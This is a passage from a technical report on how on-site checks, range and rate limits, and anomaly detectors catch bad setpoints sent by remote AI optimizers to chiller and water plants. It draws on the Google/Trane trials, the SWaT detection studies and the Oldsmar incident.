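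They also don't identify which software detected the breaches. If it ran off site, the plant depended on the remote service to report its own failure. When no action survived the optimizer's filters, the optimizer gave up control, which it can do only while its software is running well enough. To detect a complete crash, the plant needs a watchdog timer, like the heartbeat test in the patent.

### Three months of alternating days

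The team alternated days between the optimizer and the plant's rules, so both were tested in a similar mix of weather and of weekdays and weekends. It then compared hours with similar temperature and load, and weighted each result by the time spent in those conditions. For example, if the optimizer saved 15% in conditions that made up 60% of the hours and 5% in the rest, its overall saving would be 11%. The reported savings of 9% and 13% are weighted averages of this kind.

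The schedule also tested the handover of control. Alternating days for three months involves up to 90 planned changes, so a fault in the ordinary handover would probably have shown up. A planned change is easier than an emergency one, though, because it doesn't have to happen while something else is going wrong.

The savings were largest when the load was low and the weather cool. Luo and colleagues suggest that in hot weather with a heavy load, the machines ran close to full capacity, which left the optimizer fewer choices. The plant also has less spare capacity in those conditions to absorb a mistake such as stopping a chiller too soon. The trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, so they probably included fewer hot, high-load hours than a full summer would.

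The optimizer kept within the 24 measurement limits most of the time, about as reliably as the plant's rules did. This is reassuring about the optimizer and the BMS together, but the result can't be credited to either one alone. If the optimizer sent a bad action and the BMS corrected it, the measurements would look as good as if the action had been sound.

Some limits were so tight that both the optimizer and the plant's old rules broke them. The facility managers had never needed to write limits in this form. They could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but found it hard to list every unacceptable one in advance. When the old rules regularly break a new limit and nobody has noticed a problem, the limit is probably wrong. But it could be right if the plant has been running badly for years, so engineers should find out why the limit is there before they relax it.

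### How the team found conflicting limits

When conflicting limits left the optimizer with nothing to send, the engineers traced the problem through its filters to narrow down which limits conflicted. They then worked out with Trane how to fix them.

Such conflicts are hard to spot in a list because any two of the limits may be compatible. Take three limits on condenser water:

- run at most one pump;
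- keep the flow at or above 2,000 gallons per minute;
- take no more than 1,800 gallons per minute from any pump.

A plant can meet any two of these, but not all three. With two pumps it can supply 2,000 gallons per minute without overloading either, and with one pump it can stay below 1,800. The 83 limits in the trials form 3,403 pairs and 91,881 groups of three, so nobody could have reviewed them all by hand. Once a conflict has occurred, an engineer can remove one limit at a time and see whether any combinations reappear. That takes at most 83 attempts, but it can miss the cause if two separate conflicts occur together.

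The team also regularly compared the optimizer's decisions with those of the plant's rules and found limits that had kept the optimizer from using some of the rules' settings. The team and Trane then relaxed those limits. The comparison is less useful for finding limits that are too loose. The optimizer saves energy by departing from the old rules, so a departure doesn't by itself show that a limit is missing.

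Under two-layer verification, if the team relaxes a limit only in the remote list, the BMS may still block the action. If the same engineers relax it in both lists after the same discussion, any mistake will be in both. A plant can reduce this risk by having someone who was not in the discussion approve the change to the local list.

### What the published accounts leave out

Neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues published the rules in the local control system, the number of recommendations it changed or rejected, or any test in which they deliberately sent it bad recommendations. The patent lists possible tests but gives no results.

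A count of the recommendations that the BMS changed or refused would have helped explain the 9% and 13% savings. The optimizer was in control for about 45 days at each site and made 288 recommendations a day, so the BMS would have received nearly 13,000 per site. Changing five of them would hardly have affected the results, but if the BMS changed 2,000, the savings partly reflect its corrections, and the optimizer might have performed quite differently without them.

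### Phaidra's account of its own design

Jim Gao later co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for cooling plants and other industrial systems. Phaidra's articles describe a similar arrangement, but they are a vendor's account and include no measurements of how well the checks work.

Phaidra's *AI controls support AI demand surge* (2024) describes a plant whose Sequence of Operations "acts as a limiter" and makes a final safety check on the AI's setpoint changes. The description comes from the log of a fictional data-centre operator, which Phaidra says it wrote to reflect its conversations with people in the industry. The log therefore describes what Phaidra intends its product to do, not what happened at a particular plant. Phaidra writes that the limiter stops "outrageous changes" but doesn't explain how. A Sequence of Operations normally chooses setpoints, so it needs extra logic to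 check the AI's. If it allowed only small departures from its own choices, it would block much of the saving.

Phaidra's *Virtual Plant Operator Technology* (2024) lists the checks made at the plant and those made on Phaidra's infrastructure. The local checks cover measured conditions such as temperature and pressure, the limits of individual machines, the connection to the AI and a manual override. Phaidra's infrastructure checks for bad or old data, setpoints outside their allowed ranges and failures in its own service. The list therefore puts the range check on Phaidra's side, whereas the fictional log puts the final check in the plant. A plant may well have both, but a buyer should ask which setpoint limits still apply if Phaidra's software fails.

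The plant returns to local control if sensors drift, the connection is lost, limits are configured wrongly or a cyberattack is detected. A wrongly configured limit is probably the hardest of these to detect. Phaidra gives the example of a plant whose operators follow unwritten limits, which the AI can stay within only after someone tells the company about them.

Like Google in 2018, Phaidra starts with limits tighter than the plant requires and loosens them as operators gain confidence. In the fictional log, this happens after a few months of stable control. But by then the optimizer has been tested only inside the tight limits, and it may not have been through a heat wave or a pump failure. A plant that loosens its limits in April after a calm winter has no record of how the optimizer behaves in July, so it would be safer to loosen them separately for each season.

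## How many bad setpoints the checks catch

Without rejection counts from Google or Phaidra, the best available figures come from experiments in which researchers attacked small water plants. The researchers counted alarms about attacks rather than refusals of an optimizer's setpoints, so their figures don't directly measure how many bad setpoints the checks catch.

### A year of recommendations

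Three quantities describe how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of bad recommendations it stops. The false-rejection rate is the share of sound recommendations it refuses. Harm before detection is the damage or waste that builds up from when a bad setpoint takes effect until the plant removes it.

An optimizer that sends a recommendation every five minutes sends 105,120 a year. Suppose that one in 1,000 is bad, and that the checks stop 90% of the bad ones and refuse 1% of the sound ones. (All three rates are invented for illustration.)

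| | Bad | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 105 | 105,015 | 105,120 |
| Refused | 95 | 1,050 | 1,145 |
| Accepted | 10 | 103,965 | 103,975 |

About ten bad recommendations a year reach the equipment. The checks reject about three recommendations a day, and only one rejection in twelve involves a real fault. An operator who overrides every rejection without investigating will be right eleven times out of twelve, and after a few months of this many operators would probably stop investigating.

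Raising the detection rate hardly increases the share of refusals that catch real faults. At 99% detection, only one bad recommendation a year gets through, but still only one refusal in eleven catches a real fault. Cutting the false-rejection rate to 0.1% helps far more, raising that share to nearly half. A better optimizer lowers the share. If only one recommendation in 10,000 is bad, only about one refusal in 112 catches a real fault.

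However, the plant doesn't have to report every rejection. If it keeps the previous setpoints until the next message, 1,050 false rejections would leave it running on slightly outdated setpoints for about 88 hours a year, which is a small loss. It could call the operator only after three rejections in a row, which would happen by chance about once in ten years if false rejections were independent. They often aren't, since one miscalibrated thermometer can cause a dozen in an hour, but in that case the operator has a fault to fix.

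Bad setpoints also come in runs. An optimizer with a stuck sensor may send twelve in an hour, so the 105 in the table might come from only nine or ten episodes. A check that misses the first of twelve bad setpoints and refuses the rest has a detection rate of 92% by setpoint and 100% by episode. Counting by episode is usually more informative, as long as the plant also records how long each episode lasted.

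Ranking checks by the harm done before detection can reverse a ranking based on detection rates. Suppose that ten bad setpoints each make the water 2°F too warm. One check stops nine immediately and misses the tenth, which stays in force for a day and causes 48 degree-hours of excess warmth. Another check lets all ten through but removes each after half an hour, for a total of 10 degree-hours. The second check is better for comfort, but it would be useless for a pump that can run dry within a minute.

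### Attack teams at a water-treatment plant

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a small working plant in Singapore built for security research. Water passes through six stages, including chemical dosing, fine filtration and reverse osmosis. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, Adepu and Mathur (2018) report how their detection system, Water Defense, performed there against outside teams.

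Water Defense tests invariants, which are conditions that must hold if the plant is working normally. Some apply only in a particular state. When an inlet valve is open, for example, the flow meter behind it must show flow. Others always apply, such as the balance of water in a tank:

next level = present level + α × (inflow − outflow)

Here α converts flow into a change of level. The system compares the calculated level with the sensor's reading and raises an alarm if the average difference over several readings exceeds a threshold. These are the same kinds of test as the interlocks and mass balances described earlier, but Water Defense only raises alarms, without blocking commands.

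In the developers' own tests, the checks caught 33 of 37 attacks, or 89%. At the first public event, in 2016, they caught 10 of 18. The developers then added rules, and at the 2017 event the checks caught 21 of 31, bringing the total for the two events to 63%. The lower rate at the public events suggests that people who test their own checks tend to choose faults that the checks can catch.

The system wasn't meant to catch many of the attacks it missed. Six of the eight it missed in 2016 blanked a screen or blocked data but didn't disturb the treatment process while the judges watched. It missed the other two because its rules were incomplete. One opened a valve in a part of the process that the rules didn't cover, and the other interfered with a dosing pump when no rule covered the water's chemistry.

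For 2017, Adepu and Mathur report a second version that used the same rules but took its data from the historian, the database that stores the plant's readings.

| What the attack changed | Attacks | Caught in the controllers | Caught from the historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valves, pumps, pressure, levels or dosing | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Data in the controllers | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Operators' displays | 3 | 2 | 2 |
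| Stored data | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sensor connections | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 21 | 24 |

The last group matters most for a plant with a remote optimizer. When a sensor's signal stopped for a few seconds, the controller and the rules kept using its last value. The values still balanced because none had changed. A longer interruption would probably have triggered an alarm, but a check on the age of each reading would have found the problem sooner.

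The results also show why it helps to compare several instruments. To hide that one pump is running, an attacker would have to falsify a flow meter and the level readings of the tanks on both sides of the pump. An accidental sensor fault doesn't produce matching false readings on other instruments, so cross-checks should work at least as well against it.

Adepu and Mathur saw no false alarms in normal operation after the 2017 event. A worn valve that opened slowly did set off alarms, but they didn't count these as false because the fault was real. During the events, the judges recorded only attacks that achieved their aim, so nobody knows whether some of the other alarms were false. The study reports that the 2016 detections were immediate but gives no times, so the harm done before detection is unmeasured.

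A rule that raises an alarm can instead block a command if it runs before the command takes effect. *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) suggests such a rule for SWaT, where the plant would override a manual command to open an inlet valve when the tank is already above its high mark. Like similar checks, this works only if the level sensor is right.

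### Simple limits and learned models

Researchers have since tested dozens of other methods on recordings from SWaT, most of which use neural networks. Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues asked whether much simpler tests would work as well (*Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, 2022). For each sensor and actuator, they learned the normal range from attack-free data and then doubled its width to allow for noise. If a chiller's water had stayed between 42 and 50°F, for example, the test would allow 38 to 54°F. They did the same for the rate of change, for the time a value stays constant, and for how often each value occurs.

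| Test | Attacks caught, of 36 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 23 | 9 |
| Rate of change | 25 | 64 |
| Time at one value | 14 | 4 |
| Frequency of values | 13 | 0 |
| All four together | 27 | 23 |

Twelve more complicated methods caught 25 on average, so the simple tests did well by comparison. The simple tests also caught 86% of the attacks on a model of power generation and storage and 64% on a water-distribution model. They caught only 22% on a third plant, partly because some of the attacks there never affected the physical process. The more complicated methods also did poorly on that plant.

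The rate test caught slightly more attacks than the range test but raised seven times as many false alarms. A rate limit on a setpoint should do better, because a setpoint has no measurement noise. Of the 51 sensors and actuators, Wolsing and colleagues also left out seven whose behaviour in the test data no longer matched the training data, but a plant could not ignore an instrument it needs.

A newer system, GeCo, learns an equation for each reading from past data. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, give the one it found for a SWaT tank:

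next level = present level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

An engineer can see at once that this is the tank balance from Water Defense, with a small correction for error. GeCo then adds up the prediction errors over time, so that it can catch small but persistent ones:

new sum = max(0, old sum + size of error − allowance)

A cumulative sum check adds up the amount by which each error exceeds an allowance and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. Smaller errors take longer to trigger an alarm, and detection rates don't measure this delay. Suppose a chiller plant checks its water temperature every five minutes, with an allowance of 0.3°F and a threshold of 2°F. An error of 1°F adds 0.7°F at each reading and triggers an alarm at the third, after 15 minutes. An error of 0.4°F takes 21 readings, or an hour and 45 minutes, and an error of 0.3°F never triggers an alarm.

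The same study compared GeCo with rules written by experts. The researchers collected 63 published invariants for SWaT, dropped 16 that raised too many false alerts and 14 duplicates, and ran the remaining 33 on the recorded attacks.

| Method | Attacks caught, of 36 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 33 expert rules | 19 | 3 |
| Four simple tests | 27 | 18 |
| GeCo | 31 | 4 |
| Rules found automatically in the data | 31 | 182 |

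(The simple tests have fewer false alarms here than in the previous table because this study ignored alarms within a minute of an attack.)

The expert rules caught only about half of the attacks, which is discouraging for a plant that plans to write its checks by hand. They raised three false alarms, but would have raised many more if the researchers had kept the 16 noisy rules. GeCo's figures may also overstate its performance, since the researchers chose two of its settings separately for each plant. Even so, its equations covered nearly the whole process, while the experts wrote rules only for the parts they thought of.

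A single score can hide these differences. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports on a comparison in which one method had the best accuracy, another found the most attacks and a third had the best timing. A buyer should ask a vendor for separate figures on detections, false alarms and delays.

### From staged attacks to honest mistakes

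About 12% of the test data in the SWaT recordings came from periods under attack, according to *SRLR* (2025), a paper on another detection method. This makes alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in a working plant, where attacks are rarer.

About 95% of GeCo's alarm time coincided with an attack, and its alarms covered 79% of the time under attack. Since attacks took up 12% of the test time, these figures imply that GeCo raised alarms during about 0.6% of normal time. At the more realistic rate in the illustrative year, with one moment in 1,000 bad, about 12% of its alarm time would be justified. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because some of the "false" time came just after an attack, when the plant was still recovering. Even so, one of the best systems tested would give operators mostly false alarms.

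The attacks also differed in size from an optimizer's mistakes. Wolsing and colleagues found that many of them pushed a reading far outside its normal range, froze it or made it jump. An optimizer with a wrong unit or a software fault might do the same, but one with a drifting sensor or a slightly wrong model would send setpoints a degree or two off. Simple limits would catch fewer of those than they did of the attacks.

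A plant can also obey every physical law while following a bad setpoint. If an optimizer asks for 50°F chilled water on a humid afternoon, the valves open, the heat balances and the chiller reaches 50°F, so an invariant that tests whether the plant is behaving normally will pass. To catch the mistake, someone has to write a rule about humidity. The SWaT rules include a few of this kind. One requires a pump to be off when the filter pressure is too high, and it caught an attack.

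Two of the 2016 attacks changed the level setpoint of a tank, which makes them the closest match to a bad recommendation. Water Defense caught both, but this is limited evidence that it could check a remote optimizer. In a similar attack on chemical dosing, it raised an alarm because the attacker's setpoints differed from the ones stored in its rules. That check works only where setpoints rarely change, and with a remote optimizer it would raise an alarm every five minutes. Learned ranges have a related problem. Like limits based on operating history, they reject settings that the old rules never tried.

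The tests therefore give a fair idea of how well checks catch large, sudden faults in a plant that otherwise runs the same way every day. They provide little evidence about how well checks catch moderate mistakes by an optimizer, and none about waste.

### Oldsmar

On 5 February 2021, someone raised the setpoint for sodium hydroxide at the waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida. The chemical makes water less acidic but is caustic in large amounts. The county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, said the setpoint went "from about 100 parts per million to 11,100 parts per million" (Connecticut Public, 2021).

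The first official account is the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021). At 8:00 a.m., an operator noticed someone using the plant's remote access but wasn't worried, because supervisors often used it. At 1:30 p.m., he saw a remote user open the dosing controls and raise the setpoint. He changed it back immediately. The session had lasted three to five minutes.

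Officials said the public was never in danger. According to KPBS (2021), the water would have taken more than a day to reach any customer, and the system had alarms for pH, a measure of acidity. Water with 11,100 parts per million of sodium hydroxide has a pH above 13, so those alarms would have been hard to miss. The dosing pump probably couldn't have delivered 111 times its normal dose.

It is now unclear whether anyone attacked the plant. In March 2023, the former city manager, Al Braithwaite, called the episode a "non-event" that was over in two minutes. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) reports his claims that the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and that the employee praised for catching the change had probably made it himself by mistake. But Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official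 says* (2023) quotes an FBI spokesperson as saying only that the bureau "was not able to confirm" a targeted intrusion, and reports that another agency described its investigation as still open. CyOTE (2025), a case study from a US national laboratory, still treats the event as a cyber attack.

The cause makes little difference to the design of on-site checks. On either account, the control system accepted a value 111 times the normal one, so it evidently had no effective range limit on that setpoint. A limit of 200 parts per million would have blocked the change. A rate limit of 10 parts per million every five minutes would have held the setpoint to about 110 parts per million by the time the operator acted. Neither limit would have stopped a slow change from 100 to 190 parts per million over an afternoon.

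The story shouldn't count as a measured success for human confirmation, because it's unclear who changed the setpoint. If an outsider did, the operator caught a bad setpoint that the software had let through. But the operator may have made the change himself, and correcting his own slip isn't evidence of how well operators catch other people's.

### What other incidents can and can't show

Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues report that an attack on a water facility in Texas made tanks overflow for up to 45 minutes before anyone noticed. A local rule that closes the inlet when a tank is full would normally prevent this, so the rule must have been missing, disabled or ineffective.

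Incidents like these can reveal a missing check, but they can't be used to calculate a detection rate because the public record contains mostly failures and dramatic rescues. A setpoint that a range limit rejects seldom makes the news, and a wasteful one may never be discovered.

Checks can also cause problems, because each one adds code to the control system. Stein and Gill (2018), two engineers who design cooling for data centres, write that in their experience poorly designed or implemented controls cause more major cooling failures than broken machines do. They also warn that a redundant controller can make a plant less reliable by adding complexity and more places for something to go wrong. These claims rest on professional judgement rather than a count of failures, but they're a good reason to prefer a few well-tested checks to many overlapping ones.

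### The limit in IEC 61511

IEC 61511, the process-safety standard mentioned in the first section, allows a plant to claim a risk reduction factor of at most ten for a protection in its ordinary control system, unless that system itself meets the standard. A factor of ten means that the protection may fail one time in ten when the plant needs it.

Suppose that about once a year a remote optimizer sends a setpoint that could overheat a reactor, and the company will accept overheating at most once in 1,000 years. The on-site checks count as a tenfold reduction, which brings the expected rate to once in ten years. Other protections, such as a safety instrumented system, have to provide the remaining factor of 100.

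Better test results don't raise the limit, because the tests measure the checks only when they are running correctly. Even a 99% catch rate on seeded faults doesn't account for a crashed controller, a threshold that somebody changed last month, or a check that a technician switched off and forgot to turn back on.

The standard also requires a protection to be independent of the failure it guards against and of the other protections that the plant counts. If a faulty controller can both apply a dangerous setpoint and disable the check on it, the plant shouldn't count the check as protection against that fault. The plant also can't multiply the risk reductions of three checks in one controller to claim a factor of 1,000, because one power failure or programming mistake can defeat all three. The rule limits only what the plant can claim, and the extra checks may still prevent many costly incidents.

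### How a plant can test its own checks

A plant can learn more from its own records than from SWaT. ISO's *Automation systems and integration* (2020) offers a framework for verifying and validating advanced control and optimization, with checkpoints in five project phases, from requirements analysis to support after installation. Some of its indicators are formulas, and others are pass-or-fail judgements.

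One of the standard's example indicators is the average squared difference between SV and PV, presumably the setpoint and the measured value. A plant that follows a bad setpoint exactly gets a perfect score on this indicator, so detection rate, false-rejection rate and harm before detection need separate indicators.

Replay is the cheapest test. Engineers run the checks on last year's recommendations and readings to see which recommendations the checks would have rejected. This gives a good estimate of the false-rejection rate, provided the engineers didn't tune the limits on data from the same months. Replay can't show how the plant would have behaved after a rejection, and stored data are often more complete than the live data were, because late readings have been filled in.

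**Shadow running** uses live data instead. The checks record a decision on every recommendation but cannot act on those decisions. Three months give about 26,000 decisions and reveal problems with timing and missing readings that replay can hide, but may cover only one season.

**Fault injection** is the only one of the four methods that measures the detection rate directly. Engineers copy real recommendations, add a known fault to each and run them through the checks on a test system that isn't connected to the equipment. The tests should cover all six kinds of bad recommendation, with faults in both the sensor data and the setpoints. Someone who didn't write the checks should choose the faults. At SWaT, having someone else choose them lowered the detection rate from 89% to 63%.

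If the checks catch all 30 seeded faults in a test, they could still be missing nearly one fault in ten. To support a claim that they catch 99%, they would have to catch about 300 without a miss. If the faults come from a simulator, it also has to cover the conditions the plant will meet, and a simulator built from spring data won't reproduce August conditions accurately. Wang and colleagues make the same general point about simulated tests in their survey of predictive AI systems.

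Reviewing rejections shows which rules cause the trouble. In the illustrative year, the plant refuses about 95 recommendations a month, so an engineer could look at all of them if the log groups repeats with the same cause. The reviewer needs to see the readings behind each refusal. GeCo's developers showed its alarms to six engineers, who explained 17 of 18 real attacks correctly, but only three recognized a false alarm. Two others said they could find no attack. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that even a clear display doesn't make false alarms easy to dismiss.

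Only about one in 10,000 accepted recommendations is bad in the illustrative year, so a random sample of 500 would most likely contain no bad ones. An engineer is more likely to find them by looking for hours when the water was too warm, a chiller tripped or the plant used more power than usual for the weather, and then checking the setpoints in force at the time.

### The six kinds of bad recommendation

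None of these studies sorts its results by the six kinds of bad recommendation from the first section. The first six rows of the table are therefore judgements that assume engineers have set up each check properly. The last row contains measurements, but they come from very different tasks, so they don't show which check is best.

| Bad recommendation | Message checks | Range and rate limits | Plant-state checks | Prediction | Operator |
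|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed or stale | Most | Few | Some | Few | Few |
| Outside permitted values | Few | Nearly all | Some | Most | Most |
| Changing too fast | Few | Nearly all | Few | Some | Some |
| Wrong for the plant's present state | Few | Few | Most | Most | Some |
| Harmful only after a delay | Few | Few | Few | Most | Some |
| Wasteful | Few | Few | Few | Some | Few |
| Measured, on mixed or related tasks | 7 of 7 invalid cases in a laboratory | 23 of 36 SWaT attacks for range, 25 of 36 for rate | 14 of 16 attacks on the SWaT process; 19 of 36 with expert rules | Overheating cut from hundreds of cases to 5 in a simulation | 24 of 42 students caught a wrong diagnosis |
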